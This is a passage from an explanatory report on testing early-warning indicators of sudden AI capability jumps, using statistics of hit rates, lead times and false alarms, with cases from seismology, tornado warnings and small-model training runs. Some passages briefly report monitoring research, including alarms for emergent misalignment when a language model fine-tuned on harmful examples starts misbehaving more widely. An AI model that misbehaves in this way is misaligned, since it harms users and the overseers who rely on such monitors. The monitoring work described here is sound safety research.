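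M8, one of the team's two algorithms, had a lower hit rate over a longer record. *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis* (Molchan and Romashkova, 2010) reports that by 2009 M8 had predicted 10 of 18 earthquakes of magnitude 8.0 to 8.5, or 56%. The two records cover slightly different areas and magnitudes, but 56% is well within the interval for the earlier result of four out of five (80%).

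M8's alarms covered an estimated 32.5% of the monitored time and area, and random alarms would have done as well 3.7% of the time. When Molchan and Romashkova allowed for uncertainty in the alarm share, the 3.7% rose to 6.4%. Even with 18 events, one more earthquake could decide whether the method passed. By their calculation, a miss would raise the figure to 9.4% and a successful prediction would lower it to 3.8%.

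### How many jumps a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an indicator that works. Suppose an indicator has a true hit rate of 80% and its alarm is on 35% of the time. The table shows how many hits it needs to pass the random-alarm test at the 5% level, how often random alarms would get that many hits, and how often the indicator would, which is the test's power.

| Jumps | Hits needed | Random alarms pass | Good indicator passes (power) |
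|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4.3% | 51% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5% | 33% |
| 6 | 5 | 2.2% | 66% |
| 8 | 6 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 10 | 7 | 2.6% | 88% |

Power falls between three jumps and five because the number of hits has to be a whole number. With three jumps, random alarms catch all three 4.3% of the time, so an indicator that catches all three passes. With five jumps, random alarms catch at least four 5.4% of the time, slightly too often for four hits to pass, so the indicator has to catch all five. That is harder than catching three out of three, even for a good indicator. With six jumps, an indicator can miss one and still pass, and power doubles.

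If the tester had accepted a 5.4% false-positive rate, power with five jumps would have been 74% instead of 33%. Brown and colleagues trace similar irregularities in confidence intervals to the same cause and note that no ordinary method can avoid them.

An indicator that fails the test may still be a good one. With five jumps, an indicator that catches 80% of jumps in the long run would fail about two times in three.

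Weaker indicators need many more jumps to validate. If the true hit rate is 60%, power is 8% with five jumps and 38% with ten, and reaching 80% takes about thirty. An indicator that catches 60% of jumps could still be valuable to a government, but no one could confirm that hit rate from the AI record for a long time.

Reducing alarm time is often easier than waiting for more jumps. In the next table, the true hit rate stays at 80% and only the share of time under alarm changes.

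| Time under alarm | Power with 3 jumps | Power with 5 jumps | Power with 10 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 94% | over 99% |
| 20% | 51% | 74% | 99% |
| 35% | 51% | 33% | 88% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% | 38% |

If alarms are on 10% of the time, random alarms rarely catch more than one of five jumps, so three hits are enough to pass. If alarms are on 50% of the time, random alarms catch all three of three jumps 12.5% of the time, so no record with three jumps can pass.

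The table is optimistic, because reducing alarm time usually means losing some hits. Still, an indicator that gives rare, short alarms can be validated on a record far too short to validate one that is on a third of the time.

### What happens when people try many indicators

The 5.4% applies to a single indicator that someone chose before looking at the record. People interested in AI jumps have many candidate indicators and tend to publish the ones that worked.

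Suppose a research group tries 20 worthless indicators, each under alarm 35% of the time. Each has a 5.4% chance of catching at least four of the example's five jumps. If the indicators are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − 0.054)²⁰, or about 67%. With 13 indicators, the chance is about 51%.

Trying different settings has a similar effect. Five thresholds and four window lengths make 20 versions of one indicator. Because these versions resemble one another, the chance that at least one matches by luck is lower than two in three, but it is still higher than 5.4%.

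Choosing how to interpret alarms is another kind of search. Molchan and Romashkova discuss RTP, an earthquake prediction method whose alarms could be read in different ways. A loose reading counted six alarms as successes, and random changes to the set of alarms would have beaten that score with a probability of 0.0001. A strict reading counted two successes, and the probability rose to 0.94. Someone who chose the reading afterwards could therefore make the method look either very successful or no better than chance.

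The chance that an indicator with a good record actually works also depends on how many of the candidates work. An indicator with a true hit rate of 80% has a 41% chance of catching exactly four of five jumps. Random alarms that have a 35% chance of catching each jump have a 4.9% chance of doing the same, so a good indicator is about eight times as likely to produce this record. If half of all candidates are good and the rest are random, an indicator with this record has an 89% chance of being good. That chance falls to 48% if only one in ten candidates is good, and to 8% if one in a hundred is.

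The best protection is to publish the indicator and all its rules before the jumps occur. An indicator with 35% alarm time would then pass if it caught all of the next three jumps. But the next three AI jumps may be years away, and past jumps can't count towards the score of an indicator chosen today because it fits them.

A tester who can't wait can correct for the number of indicators tried. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by that number, so the limit after 20 tries is 0.25%. Random alarms at 35% catch all five jumps 0.5% of the time, so even a perfect record on five jumps would fail after 20 tries. It would pass only with nine or fewer tries. With ten jumps and 20 tries, the indicator would need nine hits, and the power for a true hit rate of 80% would fall from 88% to 38%.

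The correction requires an honest count, which readers rarely have. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book by a developer of trading systems, argues that published forecasts of when AI will reach human level give ranges that are too narrow, because forecasters don't account for the versions of a model they could have used. It adds that outsiders often can't count those versions. The size of such corrections is also evidently hard to guess. When Saks tried to correct one well-known forecast, its range widened by a factor of 1.285, much less than the 2.3 Saks had predicted.

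Another remedy is to choose the indicator and its settings on one part of the record and test them on the jumps in the rest. The 2019 study of geoelectric data (electrical signals from the ground) did this in Taiwan. The researchers tried hundreds of thousands of settings for each monitoring station, kept the ten best, and scored them on later data. The scores fell as the test period grew longer. They stayed above the 0.46 minimum with three months of new data, but with twelve months, some fell below it for four of the seven training periods.

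This remedy works poorly when there are few jumps. If a tester with five AI jumps holds two back, random alarms with a 35% chance of catching each jump will catch both 12% of the time, so even an indicator that catches both cannot pass. Holding three back makes a pass possible, with 51% power, but leaves only two jumps for choosing the threshold and the window. With ten jumps split evenly, power is 33%, compared with 88% for an indicator fixed beforehand and tested on all ten.

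Molchan and Romashkova consider it premature to statistically analyze any prediction method with few events and a short record. Their caution is justified for an indicator that someone picked from a long list after seeing the jumps. It is too strict for an indicator that spends little time on alarm and whose rule was fixed in advance, because predicting all of just three jumps can then be strong evidence that the indicator works.

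### Assumptions behind the test

The binomial formula assumes that the jumps are independent. If a single new training method caused two of the four hits in the example, those two hits are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The record would then be more like three hits in four jumps, which random alarms match 13% of the time.

It also assumes that a jump is equally likely at any time. If jumps have become more common as investment in AI has grown, alarm time in recent years should count for more, because random alarms in those years are more likely to hit. Suppose jumps were twice as likely in the second half of the example's fifteen years. More of the alarm time falls in the first half, so the effective alarm share drops from 35% to 33%. The probability of matching the record by chance then drops from 5.4% to 4.5%, and the indicator passes. If jumps were instead twice as likely in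 the first half, the probability would be 6.4%. Nobody knows the true pattern for AI, so testers should report how much the result depends on the assumed pattern.

A third assumption is that earlier jumps don't trigger the alarms. Spending on AI, for example, may rise because a jump has just impressed investors. If jumps come in clusters, as earthquakes do, an indicator that only reacts to one jump will often seem to predict the next. Luen and Stark recommend comparing any method with a simple rule that raises an alarm after every event. In the example, nine-month alarms after each jump would have caught none of the later jumps, because the jumps were at least 13 months apart. Clustering therefore doesn't explain that indicator's four hits.

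Random alarms also need a precise definition. *Seizure forecasting*, a review of the field, describes a predictor that issues warnings at random but always leaves a minimum gap between them. This predictor has no skill, but given enough data, a test that assumes completely random timing will still reject that assumption. A tester can avoid this by moving the indicator's actual alarms to random positions in the record many thousands of times, keeping their lengths and gaps. The share of shuffled records with at least as many hits as the original then replaces the binomial probability.

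### Quiet time is easier to measure

Any record is mostly quiet time, so it gives more information about false alarms than about hits. The example has five jumps and 135 quiet months, and false alarms began in three of those months. Treating the months as independent gives an exact 95% interval of 0.5% to 6.4% for the monthly false-alarm rate.

That interval is too narrow because it treats neighbouring months as independent, when many indicators stay high once they have risen. Bowyer and colleagues found a similar problem in language-model tests that ask several questions about the same passage. With small samples, even a standard adjustment for grouped questions gave intervals of the wrong width.

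A more cautious tester could use the nine-month slots described earlier. Three of the 15 slots contained false alarms, a rate of 20% with an exact interval of 4% to 48%. This is still narrower than the hit rate's interval, which spans 71 percentage points. Slots can be related too, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

A tester can use quiet time to reject a bad indicator before any jump occurs. If another indicator had given false alarms in eight of the 15 slots, the lower limit of the interval for its false-alarm rate would be 27%. A government that accepts false alarms in at most a fifth of quiet slots could drop that indicator without waiting for the next jump.

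## Confidence intervals on lead time

A government that plans to act on alarms needs to know how much time it will have. The average lead time gives an estimate, but one based on few data points, because only hits have a lead time. The example has 180 months of data and five jumps but only four lead times, of 2, 4, 5 and 9 months, which average 5 months.

Random alarms would do just as well on this measure. When a random nine-month alarm catches a jump, the lead time is equally likely to be any whole number of months from one to nine, so it also averages five months. An average lead time is therefore no evidence that an indicator works.

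### Three intervals from four lead times

The usual interval for an average is the t-interval:

average ± t · s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the lead times (2.94 months), n is 4, and t is 3.18, a multiplier that is larger for small samples. The 95% interval for the true average runs from 0.3 months (about ten days) to 9.7 months. The upper limit is impossible, since no lead time can exceed the nine-month window. The formula also assumes that lead times follow a bell curve, and four values are too few to check this. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, argues that the common rule of thumb of 30 observations is far too low for accurate t-intervals and suggests 5,000 instead.

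A confidence interval for the median, the lead time that half of all hits would exceed in the long run, can be calculated without assuming that lead times follow a bell curve. Each lead time is equally likely to fall above or below the median, so the observed range misses the median only if all four values fall on the same side. The probability of that is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, so the range of 2 to 9 months covers the median with 87.5% confidence. For n lead times, the confidence is 1 − 2(1/2)ⁿ, which is 93.75% for five and 96.9% for six. A tester therefore needs at least six hits for even the full observed range to reach 95% confidence.

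The third interval is for the next lead time. It assumes the lead times are exchangeable, meaning every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The next lead time is then equally likely to take any rank among the five, from shortest to longest. It has a one-in-five chance of being the shortest and the same chance of being the longest, which leaves a 60% chance that it falls between 2 and 9 months. With n hits, this probability is (n − 1)/(n + 1), so reaching 95% takes 39 hits.

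Lead times stop being exchangeable when conditions change. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested prediction intervals on small training runs and found that halving either of two training settings made lead times about 2.3 times as long. For AI as a whole, the greater worry is that faster development will shorten them. The example's lead times were 4, 9, 2 and 5 months, in that order. They show no clear trend, but four values could hardly reveal one. Even a steady decline would occur by chance 4.2% of the time, since it is one of 24 possible orders.

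### Why the bootstrap is too narrow

Many researchers would use the bootstrap here because it needs no formula for the distribution. A computer draws four values at random from the four observed lead times, allowing repeats, and averages them. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the averages. With four lead times there are only 256 possible draws, so the interval can be calculated exactly. It is 2.75 to 7.75 months, about half the width of the t-interval.

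Hesterberg gives two reasons for this narrowness. Draws from a sample vary less than real samples, by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.87 for four values. The bootstrap also does not adjust for error in the estimated spread, which is like using a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 3.18 in the t-interval. Together, these effects make the interval 53% as wide as the t-interval. Even if lead times followed a bell curve, a "95%" interval this narrow would contain the true average only about 81% of the time.

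More draws don't help, because no draw can include a lead time shorter than 2 months or longer than 9. Hesterberg's correction uses a wider share of the averages than the middle 95%. With four values, that share includes even the most extreme of the 256 possible draws, so the interval becomes the whole observed range, 2 to 9 months.

A narrow interval can easily be mistaken for a precise one. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) shows that one type of bootstrap interval is always shorter on average than the standard interval, even for bell-shaped data, where the standard interval is correct. According to the paper, preferring the bootstrap because its intervals are shorter is illogical.

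### The average and the next case

Knowing the average exactly would still not tell a government how long it has after the next alarm. Suppose the record had 100 hits with the same average and spread as the example. The t-interval for the average would shrink to between 4.4 and 5.6 months. The matching interval for the next lead time is

average ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

and it would still run from just below zero to almost 11 months, because individual cases would vary as much as before. With the four actual hits, it runs from −5.5 to 15.5 months. That includes every lead time the window allows, so it tells a planner nothing.

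An average lead time can differ greatly from the lead time in a single run. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when training on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to make a language model misbehave more widely. The average lead time was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero, but in individual runs the alarm came anywhere from 20 steps before the misbehaviour to 10 steps after it.

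Planners usually worry most about short warnings. If lead times are exchangeable, there is a 20% chance that the next hit will give less than two months' warning, the shortest so far. But the next jump may be a miss. If the example's miss counts as zero warning, the record has five values (0, 2, 4, 5 and 9), and the next jump has up to a two in six chance of coming with less than two months' warning. A plan that takes two months to carry out could therefore fail about one time in three.

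Another approach is to decide how much time the response needs and count only the jumps that came with at least that much warning. If a government needs three months, the example's indicator caught three jumps out of five, and the exact 95% interval for that rate is 15% to 95%. Koshizuka and Yaguchi's 40-millisecond minimum for tokamak alarms works the same way. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when control will pass between a driver and an automated driving system, reports several such rates. On one task, at one false alarm per hour, a model caught 28% of events overall, 24% at least two seconds ahead, and 12% at least three seconds ahead.

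### How scoring rules change the average

The alarm window limits how long a lead time can be. Dimitrovski and colleagues used a window of three to seven days, so every lead time they report lies in that range. In *BATON*, lead times could not exceed three seconds, and the median on one task was three seconds, which mainly shows that the limit was too short to measure how early the warning came.

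The nine-month lead in the example is also at the limit. The table shows the effect of changing the window while keeping the alarms and jumps the same. If several alarms precede a jump within the window, the lead time is measured from the earliest one.

| Window | Hits | Average lead time | Share of time under alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 of 5 | 3.0 months | 16% |
| 8 months | 3 of 5 | 3.7 months | 31% |
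| 9 months | 4 of 5 | 5.0 months | 35% |
| 28 months | 5 of 5 | 21.8 months | 86% |

With a 28-month window, the indicator catches all five jumps, has no false alarms and gives almost two years' warning on average. But its alarm is on for 86% of the record, and random alarms covering that much time would have a 47% chance of catching all five jumps.

Leaving out misses also inflates the average. If the indicator had missed the jump in month 121, for which it gave only two months' warning, its average lead time would have risen from 5 months to 6. Counting each miss as zero months prevents this. The example's average is then 4 months, and the extra miss would lower it to 3.6.

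The National Weather Service used this rule for tornadoes until 2007. Brooks and Correia show that the result equals the hit rate multiplied by the average lead time of the hits (in the example, 0.8 × 5 = 4), so a change in either one can change it. The share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011, while the average lead time of those warnings stayed near 18.8 minutes. The higher hit rate alone would raise the combined figure from about 5 minutes to 13, which a reader could easily mistake for earlier warnings. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting lead times for detected events only, alongside the share of all events detected at least a second early.

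Choosing an indicator or threshold after seeing the results also makes lead times look longer. Suppose a tester has 20 worthless indicators that each caught four jumps by luck, and picks the one with the longest average lead time. That average will typically be more than seven months, even though each indicator's true average is five. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) set its thresholds to reach a chosen hit rate, and states that its results show the available trade-offs, not how a threshold fixed in advance would perform.

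### Alarms still waiting for a jump

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include waits that were unfinished when the record ended. The wait after the extra alarm in month 175, discussed earlier, is one example, because the tester could follow it for only five months. The share of correct alarms was 57% if that alarm is left out and 50% if it is counted as false.

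Survival analysis counts each alarm for as long as the tester could watch it. One of the eight alarms is followed by a jump after two months, so 7/8 are still without a jump. Of the alarms that remain each time, 6/7 are without a jump after four months and 5/6 after five. The alarm from month 175 then drops out because the tester could not watch it any longer, which leaves four. One of those is followed by a jump at nine months, leaving 3/4. Multiplying the four fractions gives 47%, so the estimated chance of a jump within nine months of an alarm is 53%.

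The same calculation gives a median wait of nine months after an alarm, twice the 4.5-month median lead time of the four hits. The 4.5-month figure applies only to alarms that turn out to be correct, and nobody knows which those are when an alarm sounds.

The method assumes that alarms with unfinished waits are like the others. It also provides no estimates beyond the longest observed wait, so it can often estimate a median when it can't estimate an average.

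A tester who starts from a list of jumps and looks back for alarms will miss any alarm whose jump hasn't happened yet. Epidemiologists call this right truncation, and it makes delays look too short. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from early 2020. Ignoring truncation put the average time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms at 3.49 days, compared with 4.69 days after correction. The uncorrected estimate implied that a 10-day quarantine would cover 99% of cases, while the corrected estimate implied that 14 days were needed.

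### Errors in dating the jump

If the date of a jump is wrong by three months, so is its lead time. Estimates of when AI progress accelerated in 2024 differ by about six months, which is longer than three of the example's four lead times. The hit for the jump in month 165 would become a miss if the jump came six months earlier, before its alarm, or six months later, outside the window.

Random dating errors tend to widen the interval because they increase the spread of the lead times, but an error that shifts every jump's date equally does not. Suppose the tester dates each jump by a model's public release, but the developer had the capability three months earlier. All four true lead times are then three months shorter than recorded. One of the hits disappears and the other three have an average lead time of 3 months, but the tester couldn't detect the error from the original interval.

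Even correct dates are only as precise as the measurements. An alarm in month 119 and a jump in month 121 could be anywhere from just over one to just under three months apart. Charniga and colleagues recommend treating both dates as ranges rather than using midpoints, which can bias the result.

### Lead time and false alarms

A lower threshold usually gives earlier alarms, because a rising indicator crosses it sooner, but it also gives more false ones. In *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, loosening the threshold lengthened the median lead time from 5.4 days to 5.9 and then 6.5. That extra day or so of warning came with 2.7 times as many false alarms, although the system also caught more episodes.

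Raising alarms earlier without adding false ones usually means missing more events, because the signal is weaker earlier on. *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books* (2026), which studies warnings of stress in financial markets, derives this tradeoff for a signal that strengthens steadily before an event.

Lead times are therefore comparable only when another measure, such as the hit rate or false-alarm rate, is held equal. The road-icing study compares them at the same hit rate and reports the daily false alarms at each weather station. Howe instead limits false alarms to 5% of the training runs in which the capability never appears. For an AI indicator with four hits, a tester can list all four lead times with the number of misses and the false-alarm rate.

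Tornado warnings show how a single measure can mislead. In 2012, after calls for fewer false alarms, forecasters appear to have raised their threshold for issuing warnings, and the default warning length fell from 45 minutes to 30. The share of false alarms fell, but so did the hit rate, and the average lead time dropped from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 in 2012–2016. Brooks and Correia conclude that the forecasters' underlying skill had hardly changed, although someone looking only at lead times would have thought it had declined, and someone looking only at false alarms would have thought it had improved.

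## Simulations and controlled training runs

Because few capability jumps exist, some researchers create their own. They simulate AI progress and speed it up on a date they choose, or they train dozens of small models in which the same ability appears suddenly. They can also produce as many cases without a jump as their computing budget allows, which lets them measure the false alarm rate far more precisely than the historical record allows.

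### Simulated accelerations in AI progress

A team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind built the simulation closest to the question of AI jumps. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began with the problem that most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%. They place many benchmarks on one scale with the formula

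score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α to 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year.

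The simulation generates scores from invented model capabilities and benchmark difficulties. Capability rises in a straight line until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rises two, four or eight times as fast. Benchmarks keep getting harder at the old pace. A typical setting has 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discards most scores near 0% or 100%.

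The detector uses only the scores. It estimates each model's capability, then fits two joined straight lines to the estimates for the best models over time, placing the bend at the date that gives the best fit. It divides the slope after the bend by the slope before it and flags an acceleration if the ratio is above a set threshold.

With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, the detector found a doubling of pace two to three months after it began. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also 27% faster when every model sped up than when only some did. (The main text puts the smaller share at 25% of models, the appendix at 10%.)

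The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and the detector found an eightfold speed-up no sooner than a fourfold one. This may be because very fast progress soon pushes many of the most informative scores on the simulated benchmarks close to 100%, and those scores are excluded.

Ho and colleagues then ran the detector on simulated histories with no acceleration. It falsely detected acceleration in 38% of them on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the observation window. The paper refers readers to an appendix for a fuller analysis of these errors, but the appendix doesn't contain one, so readers can't tell which conditions produced the 14% rate.

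The rate is so high partly because a slope fitted to a few models over a few months is imprecise. If five leading models appear at even intervals over three months, and random noise shifts each one's capability by about 0.05 units (the example value in the appendix), then by a rough calculation the standard error of the slope is about 0.25 units a year, almost half the real trend. With ten models over six months, it falls to about 0.10. The detector also searches for the date where a bend fits best, which gives noise many chances to produce a false detection.

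Ho and colleagues call their detection rule "ad hoc" and suggest that methods designed for data that arrive over time could do better. Epoch AI's summary of the work for a wider audience gives the two-to-three-month detection time but not the false-alarm rate.

Under the strict rule used for the invented example, this detector could never score a hit, because its flag comes after the acceleration has begun. It could still be useful if most of the rise in capability came after the flag.

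### What a flag is worth

The earlier formula for the share of correct alarms also gives the value of a flag. It is simplest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. In that form, it becomes:

odds after = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

With a false-alarm rate of 38%, a flag multiplies the odds of an acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, because the detection rate can't exceed 100%. A flag would therefore raise a 10% probability to no more than 23%.

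| False-alarm rate | Odds multiply by at most | A 10% chance becomes | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 7.1 | 44% | 75% |
| 38% | 2.6 | 23% | 53% |
| 54% | 1.9 | 17% | 44% |

For comparison, an alarm from the invented indicator multiplies the odds of a jump by 4, because its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.25.

The absence of a flag can be more informative than a flag. If the detector caught 90% of real accelerations, the absence of a flag would multiply the odds of an acceleration by 0.10/0.62, and a 10% chance would fall to less than 2%. A government could reasonably use such a detector to rule out an acceleration, and look for other evidence when the detector raises a flag, which is close to what Ho and colleagues recommend. A second, independent sign with the same error rates would raise the 23% to at most 44%. But two detectors that use the same benchmark scores would not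 be independent, because the same noise could cause errors in both.

The error rate matters more if a flag has automatic consequences. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies adopt a shared threshold for automated AI research based on the observed rate of AI progress. Auditors would measure progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. If they ran a test with a 38% false-alarm rate once a year on fresh data, the chance of at least one false flag in three years with no real break in the trend would be 1 − 0.62³, or 76%.

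Another simulation shows that the choice of measurement can also delay detection. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates evaluators who watch for the point when AI systems can complete tasks that take a person about two weeks. The simulation assumes that the length of task AI can handle doubles every seven months, and that a task twice as long costs about twice as much to test. When money runs short, the evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.

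Bova compared two ways of summarising the results. The first fits a curve of success against task length, as METR does, and it detected the crossing on time even with a much smaller budget. The second adds up success rates weighted by difficulty. It worked well only with nearly the full budget; with less, it detected the crossing late and often missed it. However, the simulation generated each success or failure from the same kind of curve that the first method fits. Real success rates may not follow that curve as closely, especially on tasks longer than any the evaluators had the budget to test.

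### Training runs in which a capability appears

Training many small models gives researchers real jumps instead of simulated ones. In the experiments whose prediction intervals were discussed earlier, Howe studied one ability that appears abruptly during training and depends on a part of the network called an induction head.

Transformer language models read text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An induction head lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once and "Ada" appears again, the head makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. This takes two steps. First, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries a record of "Ada". The induction head then finds a token whose record matches the current token. Because the second step depends on the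 first, the previous-token head should form earlier in training, and Howe used its formation as the alarm.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on an invented language in which passages repeat. The event occurred when a model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats (roughly seven times the probability) in two consecutive tests. The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10.

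Across the 30 runs, the ability appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came first every time. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training before the ability appeared, and leads ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps. Runs with earlier alarms almost always gained the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly.

Howe used 15 of the runs to set a prediction interval 300 steps wide, about a sixth of the range over which the ability appeared. The interval contained the event in all of the other 15 runs. Howe then fixed and published the rule before training new models. With a wider network and less repetition, the interval contained 10 of 10 events, and with a different invented language, 9 of 10. The intended rate was 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for a result of 9 out of 10 is 55% to 99.7%, so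 even in this test the rule's true rate could have been considerably lower than intended.

### Early alarms and late ones

A high correlation does not guarantee a useful warning. Howe also tried an alarm based on the training loss, the usual measure of a model's prediction errors, and chose its threshold with hindsight. It ranked the runs with the same correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came after the event. Howe had planned to compare the two alarms on correlation alone, but concluded that this comparison was badly designed because an alarm that goes off as the event happens can still score well.

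De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, found the same problem in a setting with many more events. Language models sometimes get stuck in a loop, repeating themselves until they reach the length limit. The researchers collected responses from three models, ten to each of 3,630 prompts, and used an AI judge and human reviewers to mark the word where each loop began. They then tested probes, which are simple formulas that use a model's internal activity to trigger an alarm when a loop seems likely.

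All the looping responses ran to the length limit, so a rule that checked only length had an almost perfect area under the ROC curve. That rule was useless for early warning because it raised the alarm only at the very end. Probes on different layers of one model all had areas above 0.96, but the best layer's probe flagged about seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before a loop as the worst layer's.

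De Negri and colleagues set each threshold on separate data so that 5% of normal responses would cause a false alarm. On two of the models, the probes usually gave their first alarm before the loop began, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. On the third, most first alarms came after the loop began. Six simpler rules, which used only the text or the model's confidence, did little better than random alarms.

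The lead also disappears when two measurements cross their thresholds together. In the study of harmful fine-tuning described earlier, Nghiem and colleagues compared the timing of alarms and misbehaviour in 24 runs. Four alarms came early, 16 came at the same checkpoint as the misbehaviour, and four came late. They scored each checkpoint separately and counted five false positives, but all five came from runs that later started to misbehave. Scoring whole runs with a long enough alarm window would count those alarms as early warnings.

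### Runs in which the capability cannot form

A list of jumps can't be used to measure false alarms, so Howe also trained models that could not develop the ability, which the paper calls manufactured negatives. Ten models trained on the same language without repeated passages, so they had nothing to copy. Five had only one layer, too few for the two-step mechanism. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) supports removing repeated passages, because it found a clear boundary between training data in which induction heads form and data in which they don't. The boundary depends on how often and how reliably patterns repeat.

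In these 15 runs, the simple rule based on the previous-token head gave no false alarms. Among the models without repetition, the highest score was 0.061, below the threshold of 0.10. The head didn't form in those models because in this language a model can predict the next token from the current one alone and gains nothing by recording the one before. Howe had expected the head to form even without repetition and cause false alarms.

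Howe then designed a "trap" language to make the rule fail. In this language, the previous token also helps predict the next one, so a previous-token head is useful in every model, including those that cannot go on to form an induction head. The simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten blocked runs.

A combined rule solved the problem by requiring the previous-token score and an early sign of copying to appear in the same test. Howe had set this rule in advance, and it gave no false alarms in the ten trap runs. In ten other runs that used the trap language but allowed the ability to form, the rule ranked the event times perfectly and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps.

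The combined rule had no false alarms across the 33 blocked runs. Howe calls the rate "certified", but by the bound given earlier for perfect records, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. Those runs include both easy and hard cases. For the 10 trap runs alone, the limit is about 26%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 trap runs without a false alarm.

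Even so, the combined rule compares well with the benchmark detector. If the rule catches every real case, an alarm multiplies the odds of a real case by 3.9 when the false-alarm rate is as high as 26%, and by about 11 when it is 9%.

AI indicators could mislead in similar ways. The share of research that AI systems do might rise because a company reorganised its teams, even if no capability jump is coming. Testing for that requires cases in which the indicator had another reason to rise, and a list of past jumps doesn't include any. Leading AI companies can't easily create such cases at full scale, since they usually have only one run of each large model. Howe suggests that they build a collection of blocked runs, and argues that this is the part of the method they could most easily adopt.

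### Rules and thresholds that did not transfer

Howe also reports many failures, most of them from 466 earlier runs on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, learns the general rule. Some networks learned arithmetic and others learned to recognise handwritten digits. In some runs, Howe had changed the training to make grokking come earlier or later.

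One warning rule, based on the overall size of the network's parameters, worked well in ordinary runs. When Howe held that size at a level where ordinary networks never learned the general rule, the median lead fell to zero. A more complex warning rule had warned 10,400 steps ahead, about 60% of the wait, with few false alarms. It also failed, because the change in training disrupted the features that had prevented false alarms.

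A simpler signal, read from the network's internal representations, still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps after the change, but it raised too many false alarms on data with convincing look-alikes. Howe got the best compromise by combining this signal with a limit on parameter size that was taken from earlier research rather than fitted to the data. This combination kept a lead of 12,400 steps and missed no events.

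No rule could keep false alarms to 5% on the arithmetic runs. Some of those networks built the right internal structure but never gained the ability, and they showed stronger signs of progress than the successful networks did before gaining it.

Another rule looked like the best indicator of all in its first test, with a lead of 34,200 steps. When Howe tested it again on new runs, under conditions fixed in advance, it gave false alarms. It had mostly been detecting changes in training rather than the approach of the ability.

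Thresholds did not transfer between tasks any better than rules did. Thresholds fitted on arithmetic failed on digit recognition, and vice versa. Thresholds also failed when they were set using too few jump-free runs. In one case, a single such run determined the threshold, and Howe afterwards required at least five in each part of the data.

The 975-step lead also depended on the training settings, more than doubling when either of two settings was halved. Across 80 runs, Howe found that the lead was more consistent as a proportion. The alarm came about 84% of the way to the event, so the event should come at about 1.19 times the alarm step. Howe then fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it at a new learning rate, where all 5 events fell within the range.

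The more general rule is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts the event between steps 6,105 and 7,480, a range of 1,375 steps compared with 300 for the fixed rule. That is most of the 1,750-step spread in the original 30 runs, so for those runs the general rule would add fairly little to knowing the usual timing.

Howe also looked at larger models published by other organisations, with up to about a billion parameters. In three families of models, the previous-token head appeared before the copying ability. In one of them, OLMo-2, the head was already present after a billion tokens of training, when the model still could not copy. These models are useful for checking the order of events but not for estimating a false-alarm rate, because all of them went on to gain the ability and the public data has only one run for each set of settings.

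All of this work is by one author, Howe, who studied one capability, mostly in two-layer networks trained on a single graphics card. The advance predictions are in Howe's own public code repository, and no outside body registered them. Most abilities that worry governments have no known precursor comparable to the previous-token head, so the rules are of little use for them, though the method of testing the rules could still apply.

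### Tipping points in ecology

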